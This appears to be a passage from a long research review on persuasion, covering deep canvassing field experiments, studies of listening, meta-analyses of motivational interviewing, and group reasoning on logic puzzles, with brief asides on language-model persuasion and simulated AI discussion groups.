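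The evidence on the law itself is weaker. In the first two follow-up surveys, the conversations made no difference to support for the ban on discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question from the third survey onwards. With the definition, people who had discussed the subject were more supportive than the placebo group by 0.36 on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, or 6 points out of 100. The explanation is more credible because the researchers registered it before running the third survey, but they had already seen that the earlier question showed no effect.

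They also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had worn off but the conversation's effect persisted.

### Taking the stories out

The South Florida conversations included stories, a video, a definition and ten minutes of friendly attention, any of which might have produced the effect. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) tried to find out which did. Across three experiments in seven places, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters, some of whom had a placebo conversation. None of the local organisations had tried this kind of canvassing before.

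The first experiment took place in central Tennessee and two California counties before the 2018 midterm elections, while Donald Trump was campaigning on immigration. One of its three groups had the full conversation, including the exchange of stories. The second had the same conversation without the stories, so canvassers still asked for the voter's opinion, corrected misconceptions and argued for their side. The third had a one-minute placebo conversation. Researchers surveyed the voters about a week, a month, and three to six months later.

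The full conversation shifted an index of policy opinions and prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over the three surveys. The version without stories shifted it by 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.06 difference between the two was unlikely to be chance.

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, it is a shift of 2 points. Someone in the middle of 100 people, ranked by how favourable they are to immigrants, would move up about three places.

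This average covers everyone who came to the door and confirmed their name, including people who then ended the conversation. Dividing it by the share who stayed long enough to give a first rating gives an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or 3 points, among people who began the conversation. Canvassers reached only 30 per cent of the voters assigned to the three groups, so the average shift across all assigned voters would be about 0.024 standard deviations, or 0.6 points.

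The effect on policy opinions was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey, on average four and a half months after the visit. Much more of the effect lasted than in the campaign experiments, where the effects of early visits had mostly vanished by the next measurement.

Both the successful and the unsuccessful version were two-way conversations in which canvassers from the same organisations asked the same kinds of voters what they thought. If the chance to reply were enough, the version with arguments alone should have worked too. The experiment is therefore evidence about the content of the conversation as much as about conversation itself. Politeness is also unlikely to explain the difference, because people had similar reasons to please either kind of canvasser.

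Conversations averaged 11 minutes in the full version and 5 in the short version, so the extra time might have mattered. Kalla and Broockman reply that if they had filled the gap with more arguments, they couldn't have told whether the stories helped or the added arguments hurt. They also point out that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. The short version removed both the stories and much of the sympathetic listening, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two was responsible.

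### Whose story matters

The second experiment, in four cities in 2016, varied the source of the story. Some voters exchanged stories with the canvasser and also watched a video in which a transgender woman recalls a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. The others only watched and discussed the video. Voters shared a story of their own in 69 per cent of conversations in the first group and 12 per cent in the second.

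The third experiment tested the method by phone. Canvassers called people who lived outside the canvassing areas or had not been at home, and exchanged stories without any video. The table lists these results with the earlier ones. The first effect is the average among everyone who came to the door or phone, and the second is the estimate for those who reached the first rating. Both are in standard deviations.

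| Subject and version | Average length (minutes) | Effect, all who answered | Effect, those who began | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, South Florida | 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, with stories | 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and video | 10.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
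| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 6.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The video alone did as well as the video plus an exchange of personal stories, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Voters therefore don't seem to need to tell a story of their own, and they don't need to know or meet the person in the story. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly change their minds by reflecting aloud on their own lives.

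Among people who began the conversation, a phone call was nearly as effective as a visit. Calls appear half as effective in the first column of effects, and much of that difference comes from people hanging up. Roughly half of those who answered got as far as the first rating.

The later trials had about half the effect of the South Florida trial. Kalla and Broockman had expected conditions to be less favourable in the two later transgender trials, because the organisation behind the first had extensive experience of such canvassing and the new organisations had none. Small first trials also tend to overestimate effects, as the early turnout experiments did, and the South Florida estimate is based on only 501 people.

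Researchers now distinguish perspective-taking, which means imagining oneself in someone else's position, from perspective-getting, which means hearing about that person's experience. Later work by Kalla and Broockman found that hearing other people's stories can durably reduce prejudice. *Analogic perspective-taking and attitudes toward political organizations*, an online experiment about a teachers' union, found similar results whether people only listened to a story or were also asked for one of their own. If anything, exchanging stories may have a smaller effect than only hearing one. The stories improved opinions of the union but also unintentionally raised support for some anti-union policies.

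It may also matter little whether canvassers tell their own story or someone else's. In WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion?*, Kalla says the effect seems about the same whether canvassers describe their own abortion or a friend's or relative's. Even sympathetic listening may add less than its advocates expected. In *Listen for a change?*, a field experiment using video calls, a story about an undocumented immigrant persuaded people just as well without such listening.

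An AI system has no life story of its own, but these results suggest it could do nearly as well by telling someone else's. Researchers have since instructed AI systems to use deep canvassing.

### Abortion and incarceration

The method doesn't work on every subject. In the Los Angeles trial described earlier, conversations about abortion had no detectable effect. Those conversations drew on voters' own stories, so the failure fits the idea that hearing a story matters more than telling one. But one failed trial has many possible explanations, and Kalla and Broockman say only that some stories will fail on some topics.

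A later trial on abortion added moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. A voter who talks about personal freedom, for example, might hear that the government should stay out of such decisions, while one who talks about family might hear about a mother caring for the children she has. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England listened for each voter's values and based their appeals on them. The trial covered 1,034 voters. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed opinions on policy.

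Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing responsiveness, because the canvasser cannot choose the argument until the voter has spoken. But an effect of the whole conversation doesn't show that matching the argument to the voter's values mattered, since the same argument might have worked equally well on everyone. Showing that would require a comparison with voters who heard an appeal fitted to someone else's values.

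Kalla told Retraction Watch that he and Broockman had run "at least nine or 10 replications in various forms". Repeated success on different subjects is reassuring, but much of the evidence comes from these two researchers, so trials by other people are especially useful. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports one such trial, on whether to send fewer people to jail. Half of the deep canvassing conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and the other half left race out. Both were compared with a placebo group.

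Both versions increased support for reducing the jail population and for related policies after a week, and talking about racism did not cause the backlash that earlier research had suggested it would. But the effects were limited after people saw an opposing message and after six months. In the transgender trials, the effects were essentially unchanged after an opposing advertisement. Canvassers may find it harder to create lasting sympathy for people in jail than for a woman in a restaurant, or the opposition in the later trial may have been more effective.

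### How many minds a campaign would change

Kalla and Broockman warn against overstating their results, since a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to shift public opinion noticeably. In the immigration trial, the share of policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent, but much of this increase came from people who were already sympathetic becoming more so. The share of policies that people supported to any degree rose by 2.2 percentage points, which is borderline statistically significant. At that rate, a campaign gains one supporter of a given policy for about every 45 people who come to the door.

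Fleischer and colleagues were more optimistic in 2016. They compared a mailing that costs $2 a voter and raises turnout by half a point with a deep canvass that costs $10 a contact and has an effect of 5 points. The mailing costs $400 per vote and the canvass $200. If the canvass had an effect of 2.2 points, it would cost about $450 per supporter. The $10 is only illustrative, and a new supporter of a policy does not have the same value as an extra vote, but the canvass's cost advantage depends on effects as large as those in South Florida.

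Lasting effects could still justify the expense, because a campaign that persuades someone in March needs them to stay persuaded until November, and ordinary visits have a poor record of achieving this. These field trials all took place in the United States and mostly concerned sympathy for a stigmatised group, a topic on which a story about one person is easy to find. Kalla and Broockman say it is not yet known whether the method would work on topics such as climate change, where personal stories may be harder to share and draw out.

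### Would a broadcast story do as well?

If hearing a story is what changes people's minds, television or radio could tell the same story to millions of people. Psychologists have found that people argue less with a story than with an explicit claim, partly because they become absorbed in it and partly because they don't see it as an attempt to persuade them. Frank would find it easier to dispute a statistic about immigration than what happened to Ana's friend.

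There is some evidence that this works without a visitor. Kalla and Broockman note that successful field experiments with mass media often use drama, including one that Green and colleagues ran on violence against women in Uganda. They also cite an online exercise to reduce ethnic prejudice that Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos tested in Hungary. It had larger effects than Kalla and Broockman's own conversations.

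Other evidence is less favourable. A radio drama that Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied in Rwanda changed people's sense of how they ought to behave but did not reduce their prejudice. A broadcaster also can't show hostile listeners that it isn't judging them, and listeners can switch off. Kalla and Broockman consider it an open question whether their method can be used in mass media.

In one experiment, canvassers played a video of a transgender woman's story on a phone and then discussed it with the voter. The whole visit lasted almost eight minutes on average. No group watched the video without a visitor, so the experiment can't show how much the discussion added.

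## Does being listened to change minds?

The deep canvassing trial on immigration could not separate the effect of stories from the effect of sympathetic listening. Other researchers have studied listening by itself, mostly in psychology laboratories and health clinics. A good listener reliably makes people enjoy a conversation more and think harder during it, and often makes their opinions a little less extreme. There is much less evidence that listening moves people towards the listener's view.

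### How experiments vary listening

*Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality listening as a combination of attention, comprehension and positive intention. Attentive listeners keep eye contact, nod and leave their phones alone. They show comprehension by paraphrasing accurately and asking about anything they missed. Listeners with positive intention respect the speaker and want to understand them without passing judgement, even if they think the speaker is entirely wrong.

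In the first of four experiments, 310 people watched a 75-second video of a woman listening to a colleague who opposed hiring a job applicant, and imagined that they were the colleague. In one version the listener nodded, leaned forward and checked that she had understood. In a second she mostly listened but once broke in with "Yes, but". In a third she leaned back, frowned and looked at her phone. She disagreed with the colleague in all three. On a scale from 1 to 9, viewers rated their sense of warmth and connection with her at 6.0, 5.0 and 4.5 respectively. The difference between good and ordinary listening was therefore larger than the difference between ordinary and bad listening.

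The other three experiments used live conversations with students in Israel. The students rated a policy and wrote a short essay explaining their view. Later they discussed it for ten minutes on Zoom with a partner they were led to believe held the opposite opinion. The partner was in fact a research assistant with about 15 hours of training. For half the students, the assistant showed interest and summarised what they had said at least once. For the rest, the assistant reacted little and seemed distracted at least once. The assistant did not argue for any position in either case.

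The students heard no arguments for changing their minds, so the experiments test the effect of listening by itself. This also limits what they can show about persuasion.

### What changes in the speaker

Students with an attentive listener felt more connected to that person, by about one standard deviation or more in each live experiment. They also said the conversation had made them think more deeply, with effects of 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations in the two experiments that measured this.

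Effects on opinion were smaller. The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from 5, the middle of a nine-point scale, so answers of 1 and 9 are equally extreme. The table gives average extremity before and after the conversation for the two experiments that measured it, one with 195 students on COVID-19 vaccination cards and one with 241 on a universal basic income.

| Topic and listener | Extremity before | Extremity after | Support before | Support after |
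|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination cards, attentive | 2.69 | 2.32 | 6.67 | 6.84 |
| Vaccination cards, less attentive | 2.86 | 3.01 | 6.60 | 7.15 |
| Basic income, attentive | 2.02 | 1.71 | 4.91 | 4.96 |
| Basic income, less attentive | 2.12 | 2.23 | 5.29 | 5.48 |

Students with an attentive listener moved towards the middle, while the others moved slightly away from it. The groups differed by 0.52 steps for vaccination cards and 0.42 for a basic income, or about 6 and 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is roughly the effect Coppock reports for a typical op-ed, but an op-ed moves people towards its author's position, whereas listening moved them towards neutrality from both sides. Average support hardly differed between the groups.

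The students did not think the basic income conversation had changed their attitudes much. On a scale from 1 to 9, those with an attentive listener rated their own change at 2.4 on average, against 1.5 for the others. They thought they had changed the listener's attitude more, rating that change at 4.9.

Listening that draws people towards the middle could still help a persuader whose audience is mostly hostile. Suppose 80 of 100 people rate a policy at 2 out of 9 and the other 20 rate it at 8. If everyone moves 0.4 steps towards the middle, the average rises by 0.24 steps, or 3 points on a 100-point scale. But the students who opposed a basic income, the group such a persuader would most need to move, barely became less extreme. There were only 71 of them, too few for a firm conclusion.

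Earlier experiments by the same research group suggest why views become more moderate. Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro reasoned in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* that people worry less about how they look when a listener doesn't judge them, and are then freer to notice contradictions in their own opinions. For example, someone might realise that they expect a basic income both to help poor families and to discourage work. Psychologists call this mixture of positive and negative judgements ambivalence. In laboratory experiments, good listening made speakers more aware of their ambivalence and made their attitudes less extreme.

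Later work found that good listening also gave people a clearer sense of what they thought. The two results are compatible, because a person can be certain that their views are mixed. DeMarree (2023) reviewed this research and concluded that good listening leads to less extreme, clearer and more nuanced views.

Being listened to usually changes attitudes without pushing them in a particular direction, but prejudice is an exception. In *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2020), people talked about their own prejudices, and those with a better listener ended up less prejudiced. Most people probably already believe that prejudice is wrong, so thinking honestly about their own would push them toward having less of it. People don't share a view in this way on questions such as whether to issue vaccination cards.

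The evidence for how listening changes attitudes is weaker than the evidence that it does. Itzchakov and colleagues propose that listening creates a feeling of connection, which lets people reflect without defending themselves, and that this reflection moderates their views. The students' ratings fit that order, but the researchers varied only the listening and acknowledge they can't say whether connection or reflection caused the change in attitudes. Good listening also did not reduce anxiety in *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, a school-wide study in which people talked about their strengths of character. The effects in that study were small, perhaps because the subject was so pleasant that even untrained partners listened well.

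Laboratory listeners also have unusual advantages, since they have trained for hours and have nothing to do but listen. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (Moin, 2025) describes a more realistic setting, in which people from different countries with opposing views took listening training together. Participants gained insight into their own attitudes and showed some sign of changing them, but the design supports only tentative conclusions about whether the training caused these effects.

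Listening had two side effects that matter for persuasion. Students with an attentive listener were far more willing to talk to that person again (7.5 out of 9, against 5.4), so listening may do more to secure a second conversation than to change opinions in the first. Those students were also somewhat more willing to share their own views with other people, so a canvasser who only listens to an opponent, however well, may make that opponent more likely to spread their views.

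### Listening with and without a story

To test whether listening helps someone persuade, an experiment has to include an attempt to persuade and vary the listening that accompanies it. Erik Santoro, Roni Porat, Broockman and Kalla did this in *Listen for a change?*, the video-call experiment mentioned in the discussion of deep canvassing. They argue that researchers had paid too little attention to the reasons listening might not help, and that there were surprisingly few direct tests.

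BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) reports an experiment in which professional canvassers talked to 1,485 Americans for about ten minutes each about whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an unauthorised immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions in the attentive, non-judgemental way that advocates recommend. This created four groups of about equal size, which got both the story and the listening, only the story, only the listening, or neither. Everyone answered questions straight after the call and again five weeks later.

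The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the changes lasted. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the subject, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

Being listened to made participants like the canvasser more and think more, yet their opinions of immigration ended up where they would have been without it. Many people had expected listening to increase persuasion, because liking a speaker and thinking carefully about an issue both often go with persuasion. The experiment shows that increasing them does not necessarily increase persuasion. Studies that measure only warmth, trust or reported reflection therefore can't establish that a conversation persuades, and neither can a user's rating of a chatbot as understanding.

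The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from listening than against a small one, which the experiment could have missed. By a rough calculation, if participants' earlier answers explained 80 per cent of the variation in their later ones, an experiment of this size would reliably detect an overall effect of listening of about 0.07 standard deviations. It would reliably detect that listening made the story more persuasive only if the boost were at least about 0.13, because that comparison involves four smaller groups. In the deep canvassing trial on immigration, restoring both the stories and the listening added only 0.06.

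This result and the laboratory findings mostly concern different outcomes. Itzchakov and colleagues found movement towards the middle, while Santoro and colleagues measured movement towards one side. On that second measure, a supporter who becomes less sure cancels out an opponent who does the same. If listening adds little, the missing stories are the more likely reason the short version of the immigration canvass failed.

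An AI system can keep up an attentive manner indefinitely, but that may not make it more persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations with a language model, which validated what people said in at least 94 per cent of conversations, whatever position its instructions gave it. Persuasion differed between those positions, so validation alone can't explain the differences. Further analysis found no support for the idea that agreeing with people is a main way to persuade them.

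### What a motivational interviewer does

Motivational interviewing, the counselling method described earlier, adds a direction to the listening. Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing*, list four skills that practitioners learn:

- expressing empathy, so that clients feel understood
- developing discrepancy, which means helping clients see the gap between what they value and what they do
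- rolling with resistance, which means treating reluctance as normal and not arguing with it
- supporting self-efficacy, the client's confidence that they can change

An invented consultation illustrates them. Ray had a heart attack in the spring and still drives everywhere. Helen, a nurse, asks what he makes of the advice to walk more. He says his knees hurt and he is sick of people lecturing him. Helen says it must be tiring to hear the same thing from everyone, and she doesn't argue about his knees. She asks what he would like to be doing by next summer. Ray says he would like to play football with his granddaughter, whom he now watches from a bench. Helen asks how driving to a shop two streets away fits in with that. He laughs and admits that it doesn't. She asks whether he has ever broken a habit before, and he says he gave up smoking after thirty years. "So you can do hard things once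 you've decided," she says. Ray thinks he could walk to the shop on days when his knees aren't bad.

Ray does most of the talking, and the reasons and the plan are his. But Helen steers the conversation by asking about next summer rather than his favourite car, and by picking out his remark about his granddaughter. In the listening experiments, the assistants took care not to steer. Any effect of motivational interviewing therefore combines the effects of listening, steering and time.

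### Compared with nothing, and with another treatment

Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies of motivational interviewing, covering drinking, smoking, drug use, gambling, diet, exercise and keeping up with treatment. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, small but clearly above zero. It was 0.28 against weak comparisons such as a waiting list. Against specific alternatives, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or a twelve-step programme, it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

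In *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 97 randomised trials of programmes to get adults moving more, with 27,811 participants in total. Programmes that included motivational interviewing added about 1,300 steps a day on average. The table compares these results with those of two older reviews that Lundahl and colleagues summarise, and gives effects in standard deviations.

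| Review | Against little or no treatment | Against another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (2003), several behaviours | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Vasilaki and colleagues (2006), heavy drinking | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Lundahl and colleagues, several behaviours | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Zhu and colleagues, total physical activity | 0.56 | 0.43 (similar intensity only) |

Every number in the first column is positive, so patients who get motivational interviewing usually do better than those who get almost nothing. The second column is harder to interpret. The 0.43 for heavy drinking comes from a review of only 15 studies, which found no clear difference between it and the 0.18 beside it.

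Few of these comparisons hold time equal. In the trials behind the 0.02, motivational interviewing took three hours less on average than the other treatment. Matching a longer treatment in less time is an advantage, and a clinic with a waiting list might prefer the method for that reason. But this result doesn't show that drawing out a patient's reasons persuades better than spending the same number of minutes on something else.

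Zhu and colleagues came closest to a fair test by separating out trials in which the other programme was about as intensive as motivational interviewing. Only eight comparisons, with 1,340 people, qualified for total physical activity. They gave an estimate of 0.43, with a range from −0.08 to 0.93, or from about 235 fewer steps a day to 2,700 more. For moderate to vigorous exercise, two comparisons gave 0.02, again with a wide range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the benefits may come from the amount of support and not from motivational interviewing itself. That is possible, but 0.43 is not much below the 0.56 found against little or no treatment. There are too few trials to tell whether motivational interviewing adds anything beyond the support.

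The headline figures are probably too high. Small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing from the exercise literature, and Zhu and colleagues judged about half the trials of total activity to be at high risk of bias. Effects were 0.53 where patients reported their own activity and 0.37 where a device recorded it. That gap could be chance, but patients may also exaggerate a little to please a counsellor they like. The effect faded over time, with no clear evidence of any benefit after a year.

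Some evidence suggests that fitting replies to the person matters. An earlier review of 72 studies found weaker effects when counsellors worked from a manual, and Lundahl and colleagues also found that using a manual affected results. A counsellor who follows a manual has less room to respond to what the client says, as in the drug trial where therapists pressed on with a plan that clients weren't ready for. However, researchers did not randomly assign counsellors across these studies to work with or without a manual, and trials that use manuals may differ in other ways, such as being more rigorous.

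### From patients to voters

Ray already wanted to be healthier, and most trials have also recruited patients whose condition or habit gave them a reason to change. A firm opponent of a policy may have no reason to change that a canvasser could draw out.

Evidence on whether people need such a reason is mixed. In the exercise trials, the effect on total activity was 0.55 among people with a health condition and 0.35 among people not selected for having one. The second group showed no clear effect on vigorous exercise or sitting time. But Lundahl and colleagues looked at how troubled clients were, and do not list it among the factors that changed the results.

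Counselling and political persuasion also aim for different kinds of change. Many patients know what they ought to do and don't do it, so a counsellor has to turn an intention into an action. But a voter who disagrees with a policy thinks their current view is right. The closest political equivalent to such a patient is a supporter who means to vote and usually forgets. The counsellor's method may therefore suit campaigns that try to raise turnout better than campaigns that try to win over opponents.

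Patients also have good reason to trust a nurse's motives. Helen gains nothing if Ray walks to the shop, whereas a canvasser wants something for a cause. Mercier argues that listeners judge whether a speaker has their interests at heart. If so, a voter who notices that every question leads the same way may start to resist. A counsellor can openly admit to steering a patient towards health, because the patient shares that aim. Deep canvassers also say which side they are on, but a persuader who hides the aim risks losing the trust gained by listening.

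Finally, the health figures come from programmes with much more contact than a campaign can afford. The exercise programmes offered between one and 70 sessions, with a median length of 33 minutes, while a deep canvass is a single visit of about ten minutes. A chatbot trained in the method could provide the extra sessions if people kept coming back. But programmes with months of such support had no clear effect on exercise a year later, even though most participants had a medical reason to keep going.

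## Do people who argue together reach better answers?

When a patient or a voter changes their mind, researchers usually can't tell whether the new view is better than the old one. Logic puzzles avoid this problem because anyone can check the answer. Researchers can also use them to test the argumentative theory of reasoning described earlier. If people produce arguments lazily but judge other people's carefully, a group that argues should solve puzzles that most of its members can't solve alone.

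### The selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these puzzles, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The usual answer is A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. An odd number on the back of the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7, which most people overlook. The 4 can't break the rule, because a vowel on its back would fit and a consonant wouldn't matter. The K can't break it either, because the rule covers only vowels.

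In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of students solved the task alone, while between 70 and 80 per cent of small groups solved it. If 9 per cent of people can solve it alone, about 38 per cent of random groups of five would include at least one of them (1 − 0.91⁵). So even if every solver had convinced their whole group, most groups of that size would have failed. Many of Moshman and Geil's groups must have worked out the answer together.

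Others have repeated the experiment and found smaller gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite two replications, one by Maciejovsky and Budescu and one in Japan. The largest replication is *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), which collected 500 text-chat discussions, 18 from a pilot with university volunteers and the rest from paid online workers.

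| Study of the selection task | Correct alone | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil, 1998 | 9% | 70–80% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007 | 9% | 50% |
| Japanese sample, 2016 | 20% | 63% |
| Text chat, university volunteers | 19% | 57% |
| Text chat, online workers | 11% | 32% |

Participants in the text chats answered alone, talked for about five minutes, and then answered alone again. Moshman and Geil counted groups, whereas the last two rows count people, who didn't have to agree with each other. The online workers may also have tried less hard, since they wrote less than the volunteers. But the task can't have been beyond them, since in 44 per cent of the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had started with it.

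*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of the chat groups did worse after discussion. In a sample of 100 groups, 11 agreed on the right cards and 13 agreed on a wrong set, so agreement was poor evidence that a group was right. These numbers would be higher without the fifth of participants who never posted.

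Simulated discussions are a poor guide to how people argue. Shao replayed the discussions with AI agents, giving each agent one participant's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 per cent reached full agreement, compared with 85 or 96 per cent of their AI counterparts, depending on the model's settings. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the model could not recognise the puzzle, 74 per cent of the AI groups in one setting agreed on a wrong answer.

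Human groups seem to benefit from disagreement. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) found in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* that chat groups improved more when their members began with more varied answers, whether or not one of those answers was correct. Larger groups also improved more, but group size made no further difference once the researchers accounted for this variety.

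In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the selection task. Even specialists underestimated how much discussion helps (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

### Good arguments or confident speakers

A group might do well because it follows its most confident member, who may also tend to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of arguments, using a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking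 at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

In one experiment, people solved the puzzle online and then read a short argument for a different answer, written by an earlier participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched to the right one, and nearly all of them could explain why. Those who had been more confident were no less likely to switch. None of the 19 people who had been right switched to the wrong answer.

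The researchers then asked whether a married person was looking at another married person, a question for which the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind. People were therefore responding to the logic of the argument and not just to how it sounded.

In another experiment, Swiss students tried the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 groups in which at least one member had been right beforehand adopted the right answer. In four of those groups, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

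A written argument convinced about two people in five, whereas a solver in a discussion convinced the whole group every time. The theory predicts that exchanging arguments will persuade more people than a single message. But the groups had more time and had to reach a consensus, so some members may simply have gone along with the others. Only 31 of the 55 students who gave the right answer after the discussion went on to solve two similar puzzles alone.

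Other studies have found that confidence matters more. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs, the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of these pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some right answers in such studies are lucky guesses, which the guesser can't defend. They deliberately chose puzzles on which arguments were most likely to matter. Their results therefore show that people can recognise a good argument even when the speaker is unconfident, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary life.

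### How a right answer spreads

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested whether people who had been convinced could convince others. They gave the puzzle about Linda and a similar arithmetic puzzle to 12 classes of about 19 French students each. After everyone had worked alone, students in half the classes discussed their answers with their neighbours, while those in the other classes could only look at their neighbours' answers.

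In the classes that talked, the right answer spread quickly, even when only two students out of 14 had it at first. In the silent classes, looking at other people's answers had no clear benefit. In one class that talked, no one had the right answer at first, and the class stayed wrong.

The silent students saw answers without reasons, so this experiment does not compare a conversation with a text. A second experiment passed written arguments along a chain of participants. Each participant read an argument, and those who changed their minds wrote their own version for the next participants. After eight rounds, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. A text can therefore spread a sound argument without conversation, as long as readers understand it well enough to explain it again.

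Support from other people had much less influence. None of the participants who were wrong switched after learning that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer. When the experimenters told people the right answer without giving reasons, 39 per cent accepted it, but most of them couldn't explain it afterwards. Adding a good argument raised the share to 78 per cent.

Claidière and colleagues also built a simple model of how far an argument would spread. Let *p* be the share of people who know the right answer and can explain it. Suppose that 10 per cent work it out themselves and that everyone else hears *N* arguments from randomly chosen people. If at least one of the arguments is correct, it convinces the listener with probability *T*. Over time, *p* settles where:

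*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *T* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)

If *T* is 0.5, about 18 per cent of people end up with the right answer when each person hears one argument, and about 49 per cent do when each hears three. With one argument each, *T* would have to be almost 0.9 to reach 49 per cent. So even if an argument fails to convince many people the first time, hearing it from several people can make up for that.

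The model assumes that wrong arguments never convince anyone who is right. That fits the puzzle experiments but is a much less safe assumption about politics.

### Questions without a provable answer

Psychologists who study groups distinguish problems with provable answers from matters of judgement. Patrick Laughlin's research suggests that one member with the right answer may be enough to persuade a group when the answer can be proved, while groups need something like a two-thirds majority to settle matters of judgement. Many questions fall somewhere in between.

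Estimates and forecasts have right answers, but people usually can't prove them during the discussion. Karadzhov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and others in which small groups that talked did better than the average of a large crowd, and a 2023 forecasting study in which groups that discussed more varied ideas did better. But Trouche and colleagues report that, on some general knowledge questions, researchers can reproduce a group's decision just by giving more weight to the more confident members' answers. On those questions, the arguments may add little.

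Averaging people's answers reduces error only if they make different mistakes. If everyone overestimates the cost of a bus lane because they read the same article, neither averaging their guesses nor discussing them will correct the error unless someone has better information.

On political questions, people may also want one side to win. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), asked Argentinian students to judge whether conclusions followed logically from the statements before them. Some arguments were about everyday facts, and others supported or opposed abortion. Groups outscored individuals on both, by 78 to 71 per cent on the factual arguments and 77 to 67 per cent on abortion.

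They conclude that one correct member tended to persuade the group on factual arguments, while the majority tended to prevail on abortion. Their figures only weakly support this. When just one member had been right beforehand, the group reached the right answer 27 per cent of the time on factual arguments and in 7 of 17 cases on abortion. In the abortion study, 92 per cent of the students supported abortion rights and most groups included no one who opposed them, so the study could hardly test how people with opposing views argue.

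Groups of people who already agree can become more extreme. Suppose Grace meets four neighbours who also oppose the bus lane, each for a different reason. Nobody has cause to look for weaknesses in the others' arguments, and each goes home with five reasons instead of one. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, names disagreement, along with the shared incentives mentioned earlier, as a condition for discussion to help, and Grace's group doesn't disagree about the bus lane.

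Deliberative polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is a highly organised attempt to create good conditions for political discussion. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and divide them into small groups with trained moderators. The groups question experts on different sides, and participants answer the same survey before and after taking part. Random selection makes it less likely that everyone in the room already agrees, and moderators can stop the most confident members from dominating.

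But a change of opinion at such an event could come from the briefing papers, the experts, the hours spent on the subject or the discussion itself. The organisers can check whether participants know more facts afterwards, but they can't prove that the new opinions are better. Nobody at these events has the job of winning participants over, so the events are a poor guide to conversations in which a campaign or a company controls one side.

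### What this means for the argumentative theory

The puzzle experiments support the theory's prediction about conversation better than they support its claim about evolution, which Dogramaci questions. Groups might beat individuals even if reasoning had evolved for solitary thought, because several people notice more than one person does.

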